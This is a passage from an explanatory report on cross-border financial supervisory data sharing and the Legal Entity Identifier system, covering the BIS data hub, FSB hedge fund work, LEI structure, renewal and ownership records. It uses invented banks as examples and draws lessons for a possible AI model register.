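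Aggregation is a weaker safeguard when there are few firms. If the hub tells an international body that Harbour owes the three banks $18 billion, the reader cannot tell how much Harbour owes Cedar. But an official in Country A who also knows that Harbour owes Alder $6 billion can work out that it owes the other two $12 billion. If the total covered only two banks, the official would know the other bank's figure exactly. This would be a serious problem for statistics on the most advanced AI models, which come from a handful of companies. Each company knows its own number of incidents and could subtract it from any published total.

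### What the hub has achieved, and whom it omits

The best evidence that pooled data are useful comes from the European debt crisis. In 2011, investors' fear of a Greek default spread to Portugal, Ireland, Italy and Spain and to the banks based there. Hsu recalls that the supervisors' shared report was the only way for authorities to see all the exposures to these governments and banks. But the crisis came two years before the hub opened, and Hsu was a member of the network, speaking in celebration of its anniversary.

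The results since then are harder to judge. According to Hsu, the hub has analysed the mismatch between when banks must repay money and when they are due to be repaid, as well as banks' dependence on dollar funding and their exposure to financial firms that are not banks. It can combine its datasets to answer such questions. Hsu gave no example of a supervisor acting on one of these reports, though confidentiality would probably prevent anyone from publishing one. The authorities have kept the hub going for more than a decade, which suggests that they find it worth the effort but does not show that it has prevented any losses.

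In October 2023, 30 banks from 11 jurisdictions supplied data to the hub, though some supplied only part of what it collects. Twenty-five were globally systemic and five were important to their own countries. Hsu put the 25 at more than 80 percent of all globally systemic banks, so at most six were missing. Neither Hsu nor the BIS names the missing banks or their supervisors.

When a bank does not report, the data still include what it owes to reporting banks that count it among their largest counterparties, but not what others owe to it. Without Cedar's report, the table above would show Harbour owing $11 billion instead of $18 billion. The apparent shortfall would then be $2 billion instead of $9 billion, and supervisors might well consider a shortfall of that size manageable.

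The hub also excludes most of the world's supervisors. Its reports go to the home countries of the reporting banks, so a country with no reporting bank receives nothing, even if foreign banks do most of the lending there. This rule probably helped the hub to start, because every authority that receives the reports has also supplied data and so has something to lose if another authority leaks them. An AI hub with the same rule would serve only the few countries where the leading developers are based. Countries that only use the models would have no data to exchange and would have to rely on others to warn them.

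### Hedge funds as a test case

In a project that began in 2025, authorities have been finding that hedge funds are harder to cover than banks. The FSB set up a Nonbank Data Task Force, chaired by Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, to improve information on financial firms other than banks. The FSB's workplan (2025) divides the difficulties into four groups: authorities may lack the data, have poor-quality data, fail to use what they have, or be unable to share it.

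One of the task force's three objectives is to explore "whether and how" authorities could share information that would help reduce serious threats to financial stability. The FSB adds that this could "possibly" include data. The distinction between information and data matters because an authority might be free to warn a foreign colleague that a fund had borrowed heavily, even if it could not share the underlying data. The task force planned to consider private and public ways of passing on such findings, especially in a crisis.

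The FSB chose government bond trading with borrowed money as its test case. In the best-known example, the basis trade, a fund buys government bonds and sells futures, which are contracts to deliver bonds later at a fixed price. The fund profits from a small difference between the two prices, and borrows heavily to make the profit worthwhile. Such trading involves all four kinds of difficulty, and the FSB considered it a narrow enough subject to manage.

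A fund may be registered in the Cayman Islands, trade American bonds and borrow from banks in several countries. Each bank knows what it has lent to the fund, and each national authority can see the fund's business in its own market, but often not its positions elsewhere. The fund's situation is like Harbour's in the table of banks and insurers, except that here the authorities do not all start with good records. Funds often report only quarterly and without a breakdown by currency, and family offices, which invest rich families' money, typically do not have to report at all.

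Legal restrictions often prevent an authority from sharing data about a named firm, sometimes even with another authority in the same country. For example, a securities regulator might have to refuse a request from its own country's bank supervisor for data on a fund's borrowing.

An earlier FSB project shows how slowly countries may share even aggregate data. In January 2019 the FSB began collecting global figures on repos and securities lending, for which authorities were to supply national totals. By May 2025, only Japan and Mexico reported on all the markets covered, while Australia and Canada reported only on repos. The FSB blamed technical problems, such as unsuitable computer systems, and legal ones, including confidentiality rules.

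### The report due in mid-2026

The task force was due to report on its test case by mid-2026 and propose ways to overcome the difficulties. By mid-November it had not published the report or any conclusions on whether authorities can share the data. Hedgeweek's *Global regulators target hedge fund leverage in sovereign bond markets*, citing Bloomberg, attributed the delay to inconsistent definitions, limited data and legal restrictions on cross-border information sharing. An FSB spokesperson told Bloomberg that the law also constrained the collection of new data, according to HedgeCo.Net's *The Financial Stability Board Is Preparing a Consultation* (2026). *FSB may need help on hedge fund blindspots* (Wood, 2026) also reported that data-sharing rules were hampering the work.

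Authorities that measure borrowing differently would struggle to combine their figures even if the law let them exchange everything. They can agree on common definitions without new legislation, so the delay does not prove that sharing is impossible. But common definitions will not allow a regulator to send a fund's records abroad. Where the law forbids this, governments would have to change the law or settle for sharing aggregates and warnings.

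The bank hub had the advantage of covering only a few dozen firms, each with a home supervisor that had the power to demand data. The supervisors had also worked together through a crisis. AI developers are similar to the banks in number, since only a few companies train the most advanced models. But as with the hedge funds, some governments can demand detailed reports from them and others cannot.

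In November 2026 the FSB was preparing a public consultation on how to measure hedge funds' borrowing in government bond markets, and Hedgeweek expected it within weeks. FSB consultations usually last 60 days, so this test case will probably continue into 2027. The FSB had intended to finish it before deciding whether to examine other areas. According to Hedgeweek, the FSB's further work on private credit (loans to companies from investment funds and other nonbanks) is now unlikely to begin before 2027.

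## The Legal Entity Identifier: the code, the public record and who runs them

Governments created the LEI to make it easier to match records of the same borrower, a task that staff at the International Data Hub must do. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), a Swiss non-profit, runs the system, and anyone can look up the records for free. In mid-2026 there were more than 3.1 million active LEIs, but the holders of over a third of them had not renewed their records on time.

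### Twenty characters

An LEI is a 20-character code of digits and capital letters. GLEIF's own is 506700GE1G29325QX363. The structure comes from ISO 17442, a standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in May 2012. The Regulatory Oversight Committee (ROC), a group of public authorities that oversees the system, explains what each part of the code is for.

| Characters | In GLEIF's LEI | Purpose |
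|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 5067 | Prefix of the organisation that first issued the code |
| 5–6 | 00 | Reserved and set to zero |
| 7–18 | GE1G29325QX3 | The entity's own part, which the issuer generates |
| 19–20 | 63 | Check digits |

The prefixes help to prevent two issuers from assigning the same code to different entities.

The check digits let a computer catch typing errors without consulting a database. The computer first replaces each letter with a number, from 10 for A to 35 for Z, so G becomes 16 and X becomes 33. GLEIF's code becomes 5067001614116293252633363. The computer then divides the number by 97. Every valid LEI, including GLEIF's, leaves a remainder of 1.

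An issuer finds the check digits by first writing 00 in their place. For GLEIF's code, the remainder after division by 97 is then 35. The issuer subtracts 35 from 98 to get 63. Replacing 00 with 63 makes the remainder 1, because 35 plus 63 is 98, which is 1 more than 97.

Suppose a clerk swaps the adjacent 2 and 9 and types 506700GE1G92325QX363. The number grows by 630 billion and the remainder becomes 81, so the computer rejects the code. The check catches every swap of two different neighbouring digits, because such a swap changes the number by a multiple of 9, at most 81, followed by some zeros, and 97 is prime and cannot divide any of these. It catches any single wrong digit for the same reason. A string of random characters still has about a 1 in 97 chance of passing.

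A correctly typed code can also belong to the wrong entity. If a bank enters the LEI of Norland's parent company instead of Norland's own, the remainder is still 1, and only a person or program that compares the code with the public record will notice the error. In the second edition of the standard, ISO (2019) clarified how to compute the check digits and made clear that individuals who act in a business capacity can have LEIs.

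No part of the code shows the entity's country, industry or legal form, because these facts can change. If Norland's code contained the letters GB and the bank moved its registration to Ireland, the code would either be misleading or have to change, and a new code would not match the one in Norland's old contracts. The prefix, the only part of the code with a meaning, can become outdated in the same way. An entity can move its LEI to another issuer and keep the same code, after which the prefix no longer shows who maintains the record. The ROC therefore tells users to look up the current issuer in GLEIF's database.

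A code for AI models should probably also contain no information about the model or its owner, because a developer can rename a model after release or sell it to another company.

### What the record contains

If Norland Bank, the invented borrower from the first section, obtained an LEI, its public record would look roughly like this.

| Field | Norland's entry |
|---|---|
| Official name | Norland Bank plc |
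| Address of legal formation | 1 Mill Lane, Country A |
| Headquarters address | 20 Bank Street, Country A |
| Legal jurisdiction | Country A |
| Legal form | Public limited company |
| Category | General |
| Business register and number | Country A company register, 0482217 |
| Entity status | Active |
| LEI first assigned | 5 March 2026 |
| Last updated | 5 March 2026 |
| Next renewal due | 5 March 2027 |
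| Registration status | Issued |
| Managing issuer | The LEI of the issuer that maintains the record |
| Validation | Fully corroborated |

The ROC lists most of these fields. Peixoto (2026) gives the other possible categories in *gleif_ownership*, a dataset built from GLEIF's public file: funds, branches, sole proprietors, government bodies and international organisations. The system also collects relationship data, which show whether another entity consolidates Norland in its accounts.

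The record's two status fields are easy to confuse. The entity status describes the bank, while the registration status describes the record itself, so a healthy bank can have an overdue record. None of the fields shows how large Norland is, what business it does or whether it can pay its debts. A supervisor needs other data for that and can use the code to find them.

### From application to retirement

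Norland begins by choosing an LEI issuer, which official texts call a Local Operating Unit. Issuers include the data company Bloomberg, the London Stock Exchange and the French statistical office, Insee. Some serve one country and others accept applicants from anywhere. Only the bank, or someone with its explicit permission, may apply.

An organisation that already checks its customers' identities can act as a "validation agent" and help with LEI applications. In September 2026 GLEIF gave this role to eMudhra, a digital identity company, which will use its existing customer checks to help organisations obtain and maintain LEIs (Macdonald, 2026, *GLEIF appoints eMudhra Validation Agent to strengthen corporate identity trust*).

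The issuer then compares Norland's name, address and registration number with the entry in Country A's company register. It must also check that Norland has no LEI already, because each entity may have only one. If public sources are enough to confirm what Norland supplied, the issuer marks the record as fully corroborated. Some entities, including many funds and trusts, do not have to file with a register, and the issuer marks their records as "entity-supplied only". According to GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026), 87.9 percent of records were fully corroborated in the second quarter of that year.

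After these checks, the issuer assigns the code and publishes the record. GLEIF combines the records from all issuers into a single file and publishes a new version three times a day.

Anyone who finds a mistake can challenge the record through GLEIF's website. In August 2026 about 80 percent of challenges led to a change, according to GLEIF's *Global LEI Data Quality Report* (2026), and issuers took five days on average to close a case, half as long as in July. The high success rate suggests that most challengers have found a real error, but errors can last for years in records that nobody consults.

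Norland must confirm or correct its details once a year. The issuer checks them again and usually charges another fee. If Norland misses the deadline, its registration status changes from issued to lapsed. *WE BUILD Terminology*, in the Finnish public glossary Suomi.fi, explains that the code still identifies the bank. However, users can no longer assume that the details are current.

A lapsed LEI has limited consequences in derivatives reporting. Rules differ between countries, but a firm reporting a new trade generally needs a current LEI, while the other party's may have lapsed, according to Mondaq's *LEI status requirements which may lapse and which require renewal*. Norland's trading partners could therefore keep reporting their trades with it. A company that never files these reports itself has much less reason to renew.

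Norland can also change issuer, and sometimes an issuer leaves the system. The Zagreb Stock Exchange stopped issuing LEIs in the second quarter of 2026 and gave up 2,217 codes. In the same quarter, Financijska agencija, a newly accredited Croatian agency, took on 2,216 codes. The companies kept their codes, so they had no new ones to report to their banks or regulators.

Suppose a larger bank takes over Norland in 2031 and Norland ceases to exist. The issuer retires Norland's LEI and records the date, the reason and the LEI of the bank that bought it. GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report Data Dictionary* (2017) had a separate "merged" status, but the 2022 edition no longer includes it in the total, so a merger now seems to appear as a retirement with a reason attached. No issuer may give Norland's code to another entity. A court that finds the code in a 2026 contract decades later can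 therefore look it up and see which bank took over Norland. GLEIF's total of 3.35 million LEIs includes roughly 250,000 retired ones. Issuers can also mark a code as a duplicate or annul it.

### Active but out of date

GLEIF usually describes the size of the system by the number of active LEIs, which was 3,106,013 at the end of June 2026. This number includes 1,179,036 lapsed codes. GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Reporting Data Dictionary* (2022) defines an active LEI as one whose legal entity is active, and its formula explicitly includes codes with the status "lapsed". A second measure, "active and verified", excludes them and was 1,926,977, or 62 percent of the active total.

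Some of the entities with lapsed codes have probably closed. An entity's "active" status reflects the last information the issuer received, which is at least a year old for a lapsed code.

The renewal rate, 57.1 percent in the same quarter, is lower than the share of codes that are current because it leaves out new codes, which have not yet come up for renewal. Issuers assigned about 361,000 LEIs in the year to June 2026. Without them, about 1.57 million of 2.74 million codes are current, or 57 percent. When the number of codes grows fast, the share that are current therefore overstates how often holders renew.

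The formula counts every lapsed code whose entity is still listed as active, however long ago it lapsed, so the 43 percent figure does not mean that 43 percent of the companies due to renew in a given year fail to do so. A company that abandoned its LEI in 2018 lowers the renewal rate every year. Between March and June 2026 the number of lapsed codes rose by only about 28,000, while about 1.9 million codes were current. The number of new lapses was higher than 28,000, since some holders of lapsed codes renewed or retired them during the quarter, but much of the backlog is probably old.

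Renewal rates vary widely between countries. The rate was 89.8 percent in Japan and 78.5 percent in India, but in China 97.8 percent of codes due for renewal had lapsed. China had only about 101,000 codes, so it accounted for less than a tenth of the world's lapsed LEIs. The worldwide renewal rate was higher in the third quarter of 2022, at 61.9 percent, according to an LEI vendor's article, *Higher data quality due to increasing renewal rate in the third quarter*.

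Two other quality figures can make the data look more reliable than it is. The 87.9 percent of records that are fully corroborated include lapsed ones, so an issuer may have confirmed the details against a register years ago and not checked them since. GLEIF's average data quality score, which was 99.99 out of 100 in August 2026, measures how well records pass a set of automatic checks. These checks can detect an empty field or an impossible date, but they cannot detect from the record alone that a company has moved.

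An out-of-date address may not matter much for identifying a party to a contract, because the code is still unique. It matters more to someone who wants to contact the company or find out whether it still exists. An AI register would have the same weakness if developers had to register only once and faced no consequences for failing to update their entries. Outdated entries would be a bigger problem there, because a developer can change a model far more often than a bank changes its address.

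### Who set it up and who oversees it

The idea of a public register came from statisticians at the European Central Bank, according to GLEIF's *ISO 17442 the LEI code structure*. Jean-Claude Trichet, then the bank's president, supported it after his experience of the Lehman crisis.

In November 2011 the G20's leaders met in Cannes and asked the Financial Stability Board (FSB) to recommend how to govern a global identifier. The FSB's *A Global Legal Entity Identifier for Financial Markets* (2012), published in June, contained 35 recommendations, and the leaders endorsed it at their Los Cabos summit the same month. In August the FSB (2012) announced that it had set up a group of regulators to carry out the plan and a private-sector group to help them. The Regulatory Oversight Committee (ROC) first met in 2013, and the FSB founded the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) on 26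 June 2014.

The FSB had wanted the LEI system to function independently by March 2013, but GLEIF was founded 15 months after that date and took over accreditation and technical standards only in October 2015. By then the American derivatives regulator had required firms to identify themselves with a code, so firms had been using provisional codes known as pre-LEIs. The early start could have produced incompatible codes, but issuers already had a common standard and separate prefixes.

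The FSB proposed three tiers. The ROC, at the top, has the final say on policy, and any public authority that accepts the system's aims may join it. GLEIF, in the middle, accredits the issuers, monitors their work, maintains the technical standards and publishes the combined database. It has its registered office in Basel but does most of its work in Frankfurt. The issuers, at the bottom, deal directly with the entities.

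Local issuers knew the local language, company register and types of organisation, and they could store information that the law did not allow to leave the country. Where a country had no issuer, its companies could apply abroad and move their LEIs home later. Using local issuers also made it easier for governments to join, because a national body could keep a role in the system.

### Free data and a non-profit centre

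The FSB gave two reasons why finance did not already have a common code, even though nearly everyone wanted one. Firms and data companies could not agree on whose code to adopt, and nobody gained much by going first, because an identifier is of little use until others have one. The FSB concluded that regulators might have to make the code compulsory for some purposes.

Once the law requires a company to have an LEI, the company cannot refuse to buy one, so a profit-making monopoly could overcharge it, neglect data quality, or restrict access and sell the information back to users. The FSB therefore recommended a non-profit body at the centre, fees that only cover costs, and free access to the codes and records for everyone. It also ruled out "bundling", in which a provider makes users buy another service to get the LEI.

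Free access also lets outsiders check GLEIF's claims. GLEIF's *Download Global LEI System Business Report* (2026) explains how anyone can use the published formulas to recalculate the quarterly statistics from the public file. Without those formulas, it would be hard to discover that "active" includes lapsed codes.

But the arrangement also helps to explain the lapses. Banks and supervisors want up-to-date records and pay nothing for them, while the entity in the record pays for the update and may get little in return. Charging users would match costs to benefits more closely, but fewer people would use the data, and the code becomes more valuable as more people use it. The FSB's choice seems right for a code meant to be universal, but it leaves the system dependent on rules, or some benefit to the holder, to keep the records up to date.

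Competition between issuers was supposed to keep prices down, but its strength varies by country. GLEIF measures concentration by squaring each issuer's share of a country's LEIs and adding the results. If three issuers have 70, 27 and 3 percent, the country's score is 0.49 + 0.073 + 0.001, or about 56 percent. A country with a single issuer would score 100 percent, and GLEIF regards anything above 50 percent as less competitive. In the second quarter of 2026, Luxembourg scored 14.9 percent and the United States scored 81.8 percent, which means that one issuer manages at least four-fifths of US LEIs.

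Few entities switch issuers. The five issuers that gained the most codes through transfers that quarter received 8,820 in total, about 0.3 percent of all active LEIs, and one in four of those were the Croatian codes that had to move. Entities might stay because they are satisfied, or because the fee is too small to make shopping around worthwhile.

### What it costs

GLEIF's funding comes from the issuers, which pay it a fixed fee for each LEI they manage. GLEIF's *Annual Report 2025* shows fee revenue of $18.6 million, up 15 percent on 2024. The foundation employed 65 people, and staff costs came to $11.4 million. It made a net loss of about $400,000, down from $1.1 million in 2024, and ended 2025 with $11.4 million of capital.

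The revenue equals roughly $10 for each LEI current at the end of 2025. GLEIF depends heavily on a few customers. Issuers based in Europe paid 81 percent of its fees, and four of them paid about 40 percent of the total.

Companies pay considerably more than $10, because the issuer must also cover the cost of checking the record, and an agent may add a charge. Each issuer sets its own prices. LEI Code Australia's *ISO 17442* advertises an LEI for 75 Australian dollars a year, or about US$50. If this were the average price worldwide, the holders of the 1.9 million current codes would pay a little under $100 million a year in total, around five times GLEIF's revenue. This estimate relies on a single advertised price, so it gives only a rough idea of the scale.

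The fee is trivial for a large bank, even one with a thousand subsidiaries. It is more noticeable for a small company that needs the code for one transaction but must pay again every year.

### Links to other codes

Older codes such as the BIC remain in use alongside the LEI. GLEIF has encouraged the organisations behind these codes to publish mappings, files that pair each of their codes with the matching LEI. GLEIF checks the method and certifies the mapping free of charge.

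Mappings would solve most of the problem with Norland's three records. The authority in Country A has the bank's company register number, which is already in the LEI record. Country B has a payment code, which a computer can look up in the BIC file. Country C has an old name and a data vendor's code, and if the vendor has published a mapping, the computer can use the code and ignore the name. All three records then lead to one LEI, and the computer can add up the $1 billion without any of the authorities having to rebuild its database.

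GLEIF's *LEI Mapping* gives the dates of the first seven mappings in the table below. The latest mapping is with the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG), whose data services use a code called PermID. The two organisations had completed this mapping by early December 2026, according to Asset Servicing Times' *GLEIF and LSEG complete entity identifier mapping*.

| Code | What it identifies | Mapping introduced |
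|---|---|---|
| BIC | Banks and other organisations in payment messages | February 2018 |
| ISIN | Securities, such as shares and bonds | April 2019 |
| S&P company ID | Companies in S&P's databases | October 2022 |
| MIC | Trading venues | November 2022 |
| OpenCorporates ID | Companies in official registers | April 2023 |
| QCC code | Companies in the Chinese database Qichacha | April 2025 |
| GEM entity ID | Companies in Global Energy Monitor's data | June 2026 |
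| PermID | Organisations in LSEG's data | December 2026 |

Some of these files link a company's LEI to codes for things other than the company itself. An ISIN identifies a security, so the ISIN file shows which securities an entity has issued. A company with 40 bonds has one LEI and 40 ISINs. A similar file could link an AI developer's LEI to a separate code for each of its models, and national authorities could keep their own numbering.

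The coverage of a mapping depends on how similar the two lists are. More than 98 percent of LEIs had a matching S&P code when that mapping began, according to Finadium. Only a little over half had a match in OpenCorporates, because funds and some other LEI holders do not appear in company registers (BIIA, *LEI-mapping capability enhanced as LEI data links to corresponding records in OpenCorporates*). In the BIC mapping, most BICs did not qualify for a match, because only some 45,000 of the roughly 130,000 in early 2018 belonged to legal entities or foreign branches (GLEIF, 2018).

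## What the LEI system records about corporate ownership

Mappings can bring together the records of one legal entity, but a lender to Norland Bank also needs to know which other companies might fail with it. Since May 2017, LEI issuers have therefore asked every entity to name its parent companies or give a reason for not naming any. Almost all LEI holders now answer, but only about 4 percent name a parent that has an LEI. Even a company with a single powerful owner can correctly answer that it has no parent.

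### Two parents or a reason

The LEI system defines a company's parent by accounting consolidation. One company consolidates another when it combines the other's assets, debts, income and costs with its own in a single set of accounts. Manolova (2025), GLEIF's head of data quality, defines the direct parent in *Transforming Data into Opportunities* as the lowest-level company that consolidates an entity. The ultimate parent is the company at the top of the chain, which no other company consolidates. *Information required by your local operating unit*, a notice on a Canadian bank's website, points out that the accounting relationship matters, rather than the percentage of shares. For example, a company with 45 percent of the votes may have to consolidate a business whose other shareholders are small and scattered.

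The ROC chose this test in March 2016, after a public consultation. GLEIF's *ROC Policy on Level 2 Data* ("Level 2 data" is the official name for relationship data) gives three reasons. The accounting definitions apply to banks and other companies alike, the international and American versions had become more similar, and auditors regularly review how companies apply them. The ROC accepted the drawback that accounts are meant to inform investors in a business that will continue operating. Someone dealing with a failed group like Lehman needs to know other things, such as which company guaranteed which debt.

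The ROC decided that subsidiaries should report their parent companies, partly because a parent might not have an LEI, according to lei.info. The LEI issuer then looks for evidence in public documents, such as the list of subsidiaries in the parent's audited accounts. In June 2026, issuers had fully confirmed 51 percent of direct-parent links, while 43 percent were based only on what the subsidiary reported, according to GLEIF. Issuers confirm names and addresses far more often.

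### A group of four companies

Suppose Norland Bank belongs to a group of four companies, all with LEIs. Ms Hale owns Norland Holdings, which owns the bank. The bank owns 70 percent of Norland Leasing and half of Norland Cards, a joint venture with an unrelated retailer. Norland Holdings and Norland Bank both publish consolidated accounts.

| Company | Owners | Direct parent on record | Ultimate parent on record |
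|---|---|---|---|
| Norland Holdings | Ms Hale, 100% | None (natural person) | None (natural person) |
| Norland Bank | Norland Holdings, 100% | Norland Holdings | Norland Holdings |
| Norland Leasing | Norland Bank, 70%; Mr Osei, 30% | Norland Bank | Norland Holdings |
| Norland Cards | Norland Bank, 50%; a retailer, 50% | None | None |

A computer can work out from these records that the leasing company belongs to the bank and that both belong to Norland Holdings. But Ms Hale's name does not appear in them. If she also owned a property company directly, its record would show the same reason, "natural person", and nothing would connect it to the bank.

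Norland Cards is missing from the group because neither owner controls it alone, so neither consolidates it. None of the permitted reasons describes a joint venture exactly, and the company would probably choose "non-consolidating". If Norland Cards failed, the bank could lose its investment and have to pay any debts it had guaranteed, yet a search for the bank's subsidiaries would not find the company. American authorities raised the omission of joint ventures in the Financial Stability Board's 2019 review.

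### Consolidation, control and beneficial ownership

Control means the power to direct a company's decisions. Accounting rules generally make a company consolidate the businesses it controls, but some owners have control and do not consolidate. Ms Hale, for example, controls all of Norland Holdings but publishes no accounts of her own. Certain investment firms and governments do not have to consolidate the companies they own. Two companies may also act together because they share directors, although neither owns the other. Britain and the United States told the FSB that information about control would be more useful to them than information about consolidation, but admitted it would be hard to collect.

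Beneficial owners are the people who ultimately own or control a company. Many countries require companies to identify anyone who owns more than 25 percent. Under such a rule, Norland Leasing has two beneficial owners, Ms Hale through the chain of companies and Mr Osei through his 30 percent stake, although he cannot control the company. Money laundering investigators would want both names, but the LEI record contains neither. A lender adding up its exposure to the Norland group has less use for Mr Osei's name, because his other businesses would not necessarily fail if the leasing company did.

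An AI register that used the LEI system's accounting test for parent companies could miss important relationships. For example, a cloud company might own a third of an AI developer and supply all the developer's computing power without counting as its parent.

### What the public file contains

Peixoto built a network of corporate parents from GLEIF's public file of 1 October 2026. Each entity with a recorded parent or subsidiary is a point, and each line runs from a subsidiary to a parent. If the direct and ultimate parent are the same company, there is one line instead of two. The Norland group's four parent records would therefore become three lines: from the bank to Norland Holdings, from the leasing company to the bank, and from the leasing company to Norland Holdings. Norland Cards would not appear in the network.

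The real network has 170,510 lines. Of these, 89,676 each combine two records, one for each kind of parent, so the network represents about 260,000 records. A second network contains all 489,614 relationship records in the file. The 229,000 or so records that appear only in the second network connect funds with their managers, sub-funds with the larger funds they belong to, feeder funds with the funds they invest in, and foreign branches with their head offices. These links are useful, but a fund's manager runs the fund on behalf of the investors who own it. A sub-fund usually has its own assets and debts, so a lender should not simply add its debts to those of the other sub-funds in the same fund.

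The FSB counted about 150,000 parent relationships in 2019. It probably counted direct and ultimate parents separately, because about 6 percent of some 1.3 million LEI holders had named a direct parent and about 6 percent an ultimate parent, which adds up to just under 160,000. If so, the number of parent records has since grown by nearly three-quarters, while the number of LEIs has more than doubled.

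The file gives an ownership percentage for only 12 percent of the parent lines, and a few of those are above 100. Four entities are listed as their own parents, even though Manolova writes that GLEIF already had checks against circular relationships in 2025. In the larger network, 3,223 records connect an entity to itself. Most of these are probably not errors, since some funds manage themselves.

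Peixoto's networks include relationships whose registration has lapsed, so some links may be out of date. They leave out the reasons entities give for not naming a parent. An entity missing from the parent network might be independent, have a parent without an LEI, or be keeping its parent secret. An analyst would have to add GLEIF's separate file of reasons to tell these cases apart.

### Why most entities name no parent

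The official term for these reasons is reporting exceptions. GLEIF's *Level 2 Data* lists five that are now in use:

- Natural persons: one or more people control the entity with no other legal entity in between.
- Non-consolidating: the legal entities that control it do not have to consolidate it.
- No known person: nobody is known to control it, for example because it has many small shareholders.
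- Non-public: the law, a contract or the parent's refusal prevents disclosure, or disclosure might cause harm.
- No LEI: the parent has no LEI and does not agree to get one.

The next table compares entities' answers about their ultimate parents in the FSB's review and in GLEIF's report for June 2026. The FSB figures cover only FSB members, which had about nine-tenths of all LEIs. The GLEIF figures are worldwide but cover only the entities that answered, and GLEIF does not divide the "no parent" group by reason.

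| Answer about the ultimate parent | January 2019 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Has a parent with an LEI | 6% | 4% |
| Has a parent without an LEI | 5% | 4% |
| No parent under the definition | 69% | 88% |
| – Natural persons | 19% | Not given |
| – Non-consolidating | 28% | Not given |
| – No known person | 22% | Not given |
| Not public | 7% | 4% |
| No answer | 12% | Excluded |

The remaining 1 percent in 2019 were sole proprietors, who cannot have a parent.

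The reasons that entities give for not naming a parent vary so much between countries that they may not be reliable. In Japan, 81 percent of holders said that no known person controlled them. In Spain, 3 percent said this and 84 percent chose "non-consolidating". In the United States, 22 percent withheld the parent's name because of a refusal or a legal obstacle, compared with 2 percent in Germany. Some of this variation must come from the types of entity that have LEIs in each country, but applicants and issuers probably also interpreted the reasons differently.

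GLEIF counts an LEI record as having complete parent information even if the entity names no parent, provided it gives an acceptable reason. In October 2025, 2,892,126 records, or 93 percent, counted as complete, but only 135,451 had at least one recorded parent. If an AI register asked developers who owned them, it should count those that name an owner separately from those that decline. Otherwise, it could report near-perfect completeness while listing very few owners.

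### When the parent has no LEI

GLEIF creates a relationship record only if the parent has an LEI. Suppose Norland Holdings had no LEI and also owned an insurer, Norland Insurance. Suppose too that a lender had lent $300 million to the bank, $100 million to the leasing company and $200 million to the insurer. If Norland Holdings had an LEI, a computer could group the three borrowers under it and find a total of $600 million. Without one, the bank and the insurer would each report a parent with no LEI, and the public record would not show that it was the same parent. The computer could still connect the leasing company to the bank, but would treat the borrowers as two separate groups, one owing $400 million and the other $200 million.

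In 2019, 46 percent of entities in FSB jurisdictions that disclosed an ultimate parent had a parent without an LEI. The FSB's worldwide figure was 56 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the first because so few LEIs were outside those jurisdictions. GLEIF's rounded figures for 2026 suggest that the share is still around half. Financial regulators often cannot order the parent to get an LEI, because it may not trade any of the products they regulate.

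Gaps at the bottom of a group also matter, because a subsidiary without an LEI files no report and its debts are missing from the group's total. In 2019 the parent company of every globally systemic bank had an LEI, but most of their subsidiaries did not. Citi was an exception: it had registered all 700 or so entities in its consolidated accounts and had a process to keep the records up to date.

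The ROC tried giving temporary codes to parent companies that had no LEI. GLEIF's *Provisional Node Identifier (PNI) Code* (2016) proposed a code for each such parent that a subsidiary had to report. Only ROC members could see the data, and only to evaluate them. The trial roughly doubled the information that regulators had about parents, according to A-Team Insight's *Regulatory Oversight Committee of the LEI Revises Policy on Level 2 Data*. But the ROC ended it because removing duplicates and correcting other errors would have cost more than the data were worth. Presumably, one parent could receive several codes because its subsidiaries described it differently.

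### Attempts to improve the data

More than half of the respondents to the FSB's 2019 survey of authorities said the parent data were insufficient for their needs. A later survey by the ROC and GLEIF was more favourable. GLEIF's *The AI & LEI Synergy* reports that 70 percent of respondents used relationship data and 85 percent rated its quality as good or very high. People who answer a survey about relationship data are probably more likely than others to use it, and they can rate the existing links highly while still wanting many more.

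The American derivatives regulator thought the biggest obstacle was the number of opt-outs, and wanted the Regulatory Oversight Committee (ROC) to allow fewer. In January 2022 the ROC published a revised policy that merged five of the original nine reasons for opting out into one, "non-public". Entities can still withhold a parent's name on any of the same grounds, but users can no longer tell whether the law forbids disclosure or the parent refused. The FSB had suggested collecting confidential relationships and limiting who could see them, much as the International Data Hub does for bank exposures. However, an entity still does not have to provide non-public information to get or renew an LEI.

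GLEIF has also piloted the use of language models to extract lists of subsidiaries from companies' annual reports, with several rounds of checks on the results. The models found about as many entities as people did and often found some that people had missed, so Manolova expects combining the two to give the best coverage. This method could reveal links that subsidiaries have not reported, but it cannot help where a group publishes no accounts. A subsidiary found this way would still need its own LEI to appear in the public file.

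Other projects connect the LEI to information that other organizations already collect. In 2025 GLEIF set up links with Companies House, the British company register, and with the Swiss Federal Statistical Office. Companies House publishes the names of people with significant control over British companies. If Norland Holdings were British, a user could follow its LEI to the register and find Ms Hale, although GLEIF would not have collected or checked her name.

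GLEIF and Open Ownership, an organisation that promotes transparency about who owns companies, started a similar project the same year, the Global Open Data Integration Network. It encourages publishers of open data to use the LEI and the Beneficial Ownership Data Standard, a common format for recording the people behind a company. If publishers used both, a computer could combine one source's records of Norland's corporate parents with another's records of Ms Hale and Mr Osei. How complete the combined records are will depend on what each country collects and makes public.

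None of these projects can make a parent company get an LEI. The FSB recommended in 2019 that its members consider requiring LEIs for all entities in major financial groups, including direct and ultimate parents.

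## How legal mandates spread the LEI

That recommendation came from the Financial Stability Board's 2019 review of the LEI, which also examined why nearly all organisations of a few kinds had codes while most others had none. The main reason was the law. Organisations have generally bought an LEI when a rule would otherwise have stopped them trading, borrowing or filing a report. It is less clear that mandates make them keep their records up to date.

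### Required, requested or optional

For the review, the FSB sent a questionnaire to its members, invited comments from the public and met market participants in London. It also used GLEIF's figures on when and where issuers had assigned LEIs.

FSB members had published 101 rules that mention the LEI, which the FSB sorted by how strictly they require companies to use it. Under a mandate, a company must get an LEI. Under a rule that "requests" an LEI, it must report one only if it already has one. Under an optional rule, it can leave the LEI out even if it has one. Of the 101 rules, 49 were mandates for at least some of the entities they covered. The EU and the United States had each adopted more than 20 rules, while Argentina, Australia, Brazil, China, Japan and South Korea had rules but no mandates. Only 12 jurisdictions made renewal compulsory, and only for some uses.

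Coverage in 2018 and early 2019 varied enormously from one group to another.

| Group | Share with an LEI |
|---|---|
| Firms reporting privately negotiated derivatives, by value of contracts | Close to 100% in most FSB jurisdictions |
| Issuers of shares and bonds in FSB jurisdictions, by value of securities | About 78% |
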